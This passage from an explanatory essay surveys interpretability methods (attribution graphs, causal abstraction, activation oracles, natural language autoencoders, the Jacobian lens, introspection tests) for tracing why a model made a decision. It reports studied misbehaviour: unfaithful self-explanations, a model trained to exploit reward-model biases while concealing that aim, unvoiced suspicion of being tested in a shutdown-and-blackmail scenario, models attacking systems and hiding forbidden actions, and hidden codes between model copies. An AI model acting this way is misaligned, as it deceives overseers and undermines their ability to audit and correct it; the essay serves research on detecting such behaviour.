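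The same approach worked on a simple medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never mentioned the condition. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by her blood pressure. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor would find this evidence more useful than a plausible rationale, but the researchers point out that they chose a textbook case. In a less clear case, about a man with possible heart failure, they couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing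 the diagnoses at all.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given 36 + 59, Haiku outputs 95. Its graph shows two main parallel routes. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

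Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92, so the researchers caution against reading much into the exact numbers.

The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" were also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

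When a user asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The part about the ones is roughly right, since the model did combine a 6 and a 9 to get a final 5. But the graph shows no carrying, and the model worked out the tens by approximation. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by whatever method training produced. This clearly supports claim (c) in one case, and it is better evidence than most tests of self-explanation provide because it shows what the model did instead.

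### Genuine, invented and backward calculations

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three calculations that Haiku wrote out in a chain of thought. In the first, it needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it working out the square root of 64, so the written step was genuine. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. The researchers couldn't rule out a calculation that their method missed, but they think the model was guessing.

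In the third case, the model had to compute the same cosine, but the user said they had worked through the problem by hand and got 4. The model would next have to multiply the cosine by 5. Its graph showed that it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine. Suppressing the features for the 4, the 5 or the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its written working to reach the new answer. The change did not affect the square root, which the model got right every time.

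The hint test would show that the user's answer had influenced the model, but not how. Here the researchers could see the model working backwards from the 4. They couldn't see why it attended to the user's answer, because the method doesn't explain attention patterns. They also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose these prompts, which an auditor usually wouldn't have.

The team then studied a harder case, a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. It had learned to exploit, and not to mention, known biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's responses. One such bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats the team tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability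 of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. Tracing has a real advantage over asking here, because a model trained to keep quiet about an aim would be unlikely to report it reliably, although the team already knew what the aim was.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs cover only a small part of the computation.

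The transcoder reproduces the model's MLPs imperfectly. For Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features miss roughly a fifth of what the MLPs produce. In a small 18-layer model the error was 11.5%, but when the features replaced the MLPs throughout the model without corrections, the most likely next token matched the original model's only half the time on a test of less predictable words. For one garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes were error nodes, which represent what the features miss, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

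A replacement model can also produce the right output by the wrong route. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, a feature's influence in the graph correlated at 0.72 with its measured effect on other features, but the predictions became much less accurate several layers later. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a cross-layer transcoder can turn a long chain of steps into a sum of short ones, using a toy model whose real workings the researchers knew. The penalty for using many features can encourage this. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that the same thing happens in real language models. This objection doesn't apply to the Sacramento result, which came from the original model, but it may apply to the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin, since nobody reports a separate test of it.

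For someone asking why a model refused them a loan, the biggest gap is probably that the graphs do not explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for text that follows the letter B, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step happened in the attention. A graph of the applicant's refusal might similarly lead back to the line about her debts without showing why the model gave that line more weight than her payment history. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something switched a feature off.

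Analysing a graph also takes considerable time and effort, according to Ameisen and colleagues. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people have to label the features, group them and design the tests. Each graph covers only one token, so if the bank's model writes 200 tokens of reasoning before it answers "refuse", a full trace would need a graph for every token that mattered. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* builds the graphs and runs the interventions on models that have a transcoder. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire.

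### Matching the network to a procedure

Some researchers work in the opposite direction. They begin with a procedure that the model might be following and look for it in the network. Causal abstraction, introduced earlier as a requirement, gives them a way to test the match. Suppose the bank suspects that its model divides an applicant's debts by her income and refuses her if the result is over 40%. The test goes like this:

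1. Choose the activations that are supposed to represent the ratio.
2. Take one file with a ratio of 10%, which the model approves, and another with a ratio of 60%.
3. Run the first file, but insert those activations from the second.
4. Work out what the procedure would do with the first file if its ratio were 60%. Here it would refuse.
5. Check whether the model refuses too, and repeat with many pairs of files.

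Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model and the procedure agree. It needs a baseline because, if the swap shouldn't change the answer in half of the pairs, activations unrelated to the ratio will still score about 50%.

A high score is better evidence than being able to read the ratio from the activations, because the model has to act on the new value. But a high score for one procedure doesn't rule out a high score for another. A single activation also rarely represents the ratio by itself, so researchers need a mapping that identifies which combination of activations does. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can find procedures even in random networks. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, it can divide debts by income itself, so a network that only stored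 the two numbers could appear to have calculated the ratio. Researchers can allow only simple mappings, but then they may miss anything that the network represents in a complicated way.

### When several explanations fit

Tracing can also produce several explanations that fit the evidence equally well, a problem that better measurement won't solve. Statisticians call such explanations non-identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that when Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively, they found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

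The paper illustrates this with a network small enough to check completely. If we use the loan applicant's case in place of the paper's symbols, the network records whether her debts are large in two separate places, A and B, and rejects her application if either is switched on. A common test of a proposed circuit is to switch off everything outside it and see whether the answers stay the same. Here A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because they are the same size and play identical roles.

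Forcing one place on for an applicant with small debts separates the three:

| | No change | A forced on | B forced on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network does | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Prediction of "A alone" | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Prediction of "B alone" | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Prediction of "A and B" | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

Only "A and B" fits all three. Swapping Texas for California is this more informative kind of intervention because it inserts a new value instead of just removing the old one. In a large network, however, researchers don't know beforehand which changes will distinguish between the rival explanations, and backup routes may operate on only some prompts.

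This objection is more serious for the claim that researchers have found *the* circuit than for the claim that a particular change has a particular effect. The effect of a fully specified intervention has one correct value, whatever else happens in the network. If replacing the features for large debts with those for small debts turns a refusal into an approval, those features could determine the outcome. But the bank would be wrong to conclude that the model made its decision only there.

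### Dead salmons and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner had recorded so many points that some appeared to respond by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

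The paper named after the fish reports that similar things happen with neural networks. Its main experiments use probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. A probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance using activations from BERT, an early transformer, even when all of BERT's weights were random. Sparse autoencoders have also found features that looked meaningful in untrained transformers. (Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar check on attributions for image networks.)

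The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights, and compare the results:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks. If the real network beats all 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. On the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random networks. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

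A third experiment shows where the false findings come from. The researchers looked for the latitude and longitude of places in the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation. After passing through layers with random weights, they still accounted for about 38%. The information was mostly in the words to begin with, and a random network passes much of it along, so the network should not be credited with everything a probe can read. The trained layers did add some information, and the difference from the random networks was clear by the last layers.

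This criticism applies more to probes than to the Dallas experiment. A probe shows only that information is present, while the experiment changed an answer to a specific, predicted alternative, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance in a network with random weights. But researchers have found circuits in random networks too, so the criticism isn't limited to probes. The paper also acknowledges that passing the test is "a low bar", because an explanation can beat every random network and still be one of several that fit.

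The paper therefore recommends treating any explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over those questions:

L(e) = average over questions q of D( the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts )

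D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers would report how large this error remains for the best explanation they found, how much that explanation varies with the data and settings, and which other explanations fit equally well. In the example with A and B, someone who had only run the switching-off test should report that either place is enough. This doesn't need much computing. A comparison with 20 randomised networks is feasible even for large models, because some kinds of randomisation scramble only one layer and need no retraining.

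### Are single neurons readable after all?

Many of these difficulties come from the second network researchers train to untangle the first. In late 2026, several groups argued that the first network needs less untangling than most people thought. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

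Cammarata attributes much of the old confusion to weak tools and to neurons that come to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself". To someone who didn't know this history, the neuron would appear to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job rather than two, and on whether weak activations are counted.

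Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. They read that contribution using the Jacobian lens, a way of turning activations into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on texts about computer security and scripture, which look unrelated. In both, it helps the model produce "John", the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and of the author of the fourth Gospel. In their sample, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

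This helps explain why Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features much easier to interpret than neurons a year and a half earlier, since they had judged neurons largely by the texts that activate them. The new results weaken the case for building a replacement model, though they don't show that the earlier measurements were wrong. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

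A graph of real neurons would avoid the transcoder's 21.7% error and its tendency to shorten chains, but the graph's size would be the problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, that only a few neurons matter for any one token. In one open model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts that process a token raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold.

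Both findings can be true, because each neuron may be easy to describe while an answer still depends on far more neurons than anyone can keep in mind. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them were related to the fact. Even if every neuron were readable, attention would still need explaining and the model could still have backup routes. If the two routes in the A and B example were perfectly labelled neurons, the switching-off test still couldn't distinguish between them. testingthewaters (2026) also points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't check whether the results hold for closed models.

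### Two laboratories change their priorities

While some researchers grew more optimistic about neurons, the two best-known interpretability teams moved away from the goal of a complete account. Google DeepMind's team announced its change first, in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave an influential example, an Anthropic study of whether Claude recognised that researchers were testing it.

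In making the change, the team conceded that reverse-engineering a whole network was not the best use of its time. This judgment about research strategy doesn't imply that nobody can trace how a model produced a particular answer. A team that picks a practical problem and measures whether its tools help may still use patching or features, and is more likely to notice if a simpler method works as well.

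Anthropic's team, which had produced the Haiku graphs, followed a year later. Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had once aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This change isn't evidence that the computation is untraceable in principle, because a complete account could be possible but less urgent.

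Lindsey's reasons for the change make looking inside models more important. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Anthropic's models have also sometimes misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has recently put much of its effort into finding out why. An investigator who wants to know what led a model to attack a system needs the same thing as the applicant, which is the part of the trace that reaches the deciding factor rather than an account of the whole network. In the 2025 graphs, that part was often hidden in the attention.

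## Putting internal states into words

Reading an attribution graph takes expertise and a lot of time, and the bank would much rather have a one-sentence explanation. To get one from the model's activations, either a second system can describe them or the model can report on its own state. Both methods produce fluent English, whether or not it accurately describes what happened inside the model.

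### Information that is present but unused

A network can hold information without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit computes i + j, a second computes i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output copies the second unit, so changing either of the others has no effect on it. A probe on the first unit would still find i + j every time, which could easily lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

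Large networks may encode a lot of information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that a network can encode a property incidentally, so being able to read the property doesn't show that the network needs it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's behaviour changes, instead of measuring how easily a probe can extract the property. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises the result as showing no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task.

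A loan model's activations could easily encode that an applicant is a woman, because her file makes that obvious. Finding this information in the activations with a tool doesn't show that the model rejected her because she is a woman.

### Asking a second model about the activations

An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained further to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models. To use one, an auditor runs the original model on a text, copies some activations, and writes the oracle a question with a row of placeholder tokens in front. The software then adds the copied activations to the oracle's own at those placeholders, near the bottom of the network:

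new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the copied activation, and the double bars mean length. The scaling makes each copied activation, whichever layer it came from, as long as the one it is added to.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about a system prompt it can't see, such as what tone the assistant should take. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after the activations.

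The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. One group of models produced hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examined the model's internals. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%.

An oracle might do well just by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that, in which case the auditor could learn as much by reading the text. To check, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, gave the models a prompt containing only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35%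 of the time. So the oracles can read information that isn't in the text, but not reliably. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

Another weakness is that the question gives the oracle a clue. If asked whether debts influenced a refusal, it can say yes because debts usually do. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often answers even when it has little evidence, because it wasn't trained to express doubt. In another team's tests, simple rewordings of a question changed scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

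### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

That team, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, mainly worked on a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets about it.
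2. The reconstructor reads only the snippets and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better rebuilds more probable.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

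Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of all activations. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This goal doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. The team therefore starts by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where a text breaks off. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. If a description sounds like an inner monologue, this training is probably part of the reason.

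### The suspicion that Claude did not voice

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any of it. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. An attribution graph supported this, so both findings rest on evidence from outside the autoencoder.

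The audit's best-known finding is harder to confirm. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and is having an affair. In the published example, Claude did not blackmail him and never mentioned in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model look for suspicion in the descriptions. They flagged a response if the model found suspicion in even one description. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten sets Claude never voiced suspicion. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests.

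Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so the team changed things that ought to affect it. They added a vector for "being tested" to the activations, a technique called steering. This raised the rate of flagged responses on all six sets they tried, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven rewritten sets, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

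The rewritten prompts are the better evidence, because if someone adds a "being tested" vector and the verbalizer then mentions tests, that mostly shows that the verbalizer can read the vector. Even so, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* fairly objects that none of these checks can distinguish a belief from a state that merely registers an artificial prompt or the layout of a benchmark. The checks also leave open the more practical question of whether the suspicion, if Claude had one, affected what it did about Kyle.

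The rates aren't probabilities either. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than the number in which Claude openly said it suspected a test, apparently because a random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark.

### Why a good rebuild doesn't name a cause

Verbalizers invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one claimed that the text mentioned a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific claims, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They read descriptions for themes and distrust single details. These findings come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether claims about what the model was thinking are more accurate or less.

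A high rebuilding score doesn't rule out such errors. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model. Its rebuilds scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in a description to a false alternative, then rebuilt the activation. The rebuild became noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't sensitive. In a control, a similar method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the rebuilds evidently depended mostly on the gist of a description, so training would have done little to correct the details.

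False statements can even help the reconstructor. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, the two copies developed private codes in all five standard runs. The verbalizer would write something untrue that the reconstructor had learned to treat as a signal. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use these signals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt the reconstruction. But a false claim keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so their test could miss codes of this kind.

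*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation, whereas an explanation has to describe what the activation does. Suppose the phrase "file with heavy debts" always goes with a certain kind of activation. The reconstructor can learn that pairing and rebuild the activation accurately, even if the model refuses such files because of something else that the same activation encodes.

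A description can also be true but leave out the causal connection. In the later study that traced a coding error to the names "max" and "min", Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions got no better with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The same was true for both models they studied, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour. But among the edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. For a refused loan, the bank might get a description that mentions debts and refusal, which it already knew about, but not whether the debts caused the refusal.

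Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit. They gave a model 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they tried to tell from a description of its activations whether the square had caused the error. Giving the verbalizer more layers and earlier tokens didn't help, nor did training it beyond the first 100 rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done on a different prompt. That seems plausible, since answering one prompt doesn't obviously require working out the answer to another.

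Some other problems are easier to fix. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 rounds of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became much more accurate about the text. But when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. They also found that long training made descriptions less likely to reveal the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the rebuilding score kept improving.

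Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting what to investigate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an AI agent that was auditing a model with a hidden aim, the one that exploited biases in reward models. Agents with the autoencoder could find the aim without seeing the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When the autoencoder read a later layer, its descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the aim behind them. An auditor therefore can't clear a model just because a description doesn't mention a problem. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

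### The Jacobian lens

A simpler tool gives a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. It improves on the logit lens by first translating a middle layer's activations into the form that the last layer uses. The translation is an average taken over a thousand texts:

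J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over positions t and all t′ from t onwards

word scores = softmax( W × norm( J(ℓ) × h(ℓ) ) )

The first line measures how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and all later positions. In the second line, "norm" rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones that such an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

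When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The lens is a fixed formula, so its output isn't an invented explanation, but it needs more interpretation than a sentence does. The original lens shows only single tokens, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

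Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced the noise with a version called the J++ lens. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, computed a separate J for each cluster, and combined these using learned weights, because some positions in the thousand texts distort the average. In practice, the main effect of the weights is to discard the clusters that cause the distortion. The J++ lens was better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

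Because each word corresponds to a direction in the activations, researchers can also use the lens to change the activations. They can measure how strongly an activation points towards each of two words, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest alone. In some safety tests, the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding directions, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. This is evidence that recognising a test affected what the model did, though removing a direction may also disturb other things that depend on it. On nine sets of tests, the audit of Opus 4.6 also weakened the model's representation of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used those runs to check whether signs of suspicion became rarer.

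### Asking the model what it notices

The other route is introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- The description is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- That dependence is internal, and doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output.
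- The model has internally registered the fact that it is in this state, and isn't just blurting out a word that the state makes likely.

If a model calls itself a transformer but is only repeating what it learned in training, it meets the first condition but not the second.

Lindsey tested this by adding a known concept to a model's activations. To get a vector for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might have injected a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the vector while the model read and answered. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the concept correctly.

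Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. In one odd failure, with "ocean" injected, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

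Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain a decision. The experimenter inserts an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asks whether it meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally calls the word an accident. But if the experimenter injects the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, the model accepts the word as intended. The model therefore seems to consult its earlier activations to decide whether an output was its own, which we would not expect from Sarkar's argument against self-explanations. But the model never chose the word, so the experiment also shows that its account of its own intentions can be false.

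### Replications in open models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same ability in open models, again with no false alarms under the standard prompt. Noticing an injection and naming it depended on largely separate mechanisms. In Gemma 3 27B, some features respond to unusual activations and suppress other features that produce the default answer "no". The ability comes from later training. Before that, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

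The models may detect more than they report. Training teaches them to refuse some requests, and perhaps to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma, its detection rate at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Even then, Gemma detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also found that open models could detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A loan model with this ability might report that something unusual had influenced it but name the wrong influence.

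Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a model reports with what its activations contain. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the activations already contained this information, but the model could not report it. A probe on the activations found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, which had much more training but had not yet learned to act as a chatbot, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

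The probe also scored 37.2% before any training, which is better than chance, so part of the signal comes from the way transformers pass information along. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can pass this test by picking up an obvious trace, without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they moved the disturbance up six layers.

### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

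Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), tested for self-knowledge without examining or altering activations. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same facts about it. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They took this as a sign that it had information about itself that its past behaviour didn't reveal, though they couldn't get the same result on more complex tasks.

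*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. First, the models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to ordinary models. Second, a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two had different training data. Similarly, a person from Glasgow may guess another Glaswegian's slang better than a Londoner would, without knowing anything about that person's mind.

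*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) partly answers the first objection. It reports that leading models, without explicit training for it, have privileged access to how they will behave, but that this ability doesn't transfer easily from one task or model to another. The second objection is harder to dismiss, and it applies equally to the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations. All of these results are also hard to apply to a loan decision, because noticing a large, artificial disturbance is much simpler than working out which of a dozen ordinary facts led to a refusal.

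### Testing a description by changing the state

Researchers can test a description, however it was produced, by changing the internal state it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. Opus 4.6 was about to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own. About half the time, this steering made the line end with "mouse" or "house" instead.

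That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made the word more likely. A second test avoided this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did, although the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that Claude may have reacted as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized, so the state needn't be a belief. This doesn't matter to the applicant, because she needs to know what caused the refusal, not whether the model believed anything.

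Suppose a description of the loan model's activations mentions that the applicant has a foreign surname. The bank, or the developer if the weights are private, could test whether this mattered as follows:

1. Write down the prediction first. If the surname counted against her, replacing that state should lower the probability of "refuse".
2. Run the same file with a common local surname and patch the activations from that run into the original one. An edited description is quicker to use, but it brings in the reconstructor's errors.
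3. As controls, patch in activations from a run with a different foreign surname, and add a random vector of the same size as the original change. Neither should have much effect.
4. If the probability falls as predicted in step 2 but not in step 3, the state carried some of the surname's influence.
5. If it doesn't fall, try other layers and positions before concluding that the model ignored the surname. Replacing the activation at the line break outright had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently worked in Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

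Editing the file would be an easier way to test the effect of a surname. The internal test is worth the effort for a state that no simple edit can isolate, such as a suspicion that the application is fake.

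## Training and designing models whose explanations match their decisions

Developers can train a model to explain its decisions more accurately, or build one in which the explanation is part of how it decides. Training requires some record of the model's true reasons to compare the explanations with, because otherwise it can only reward explanations that sound right.

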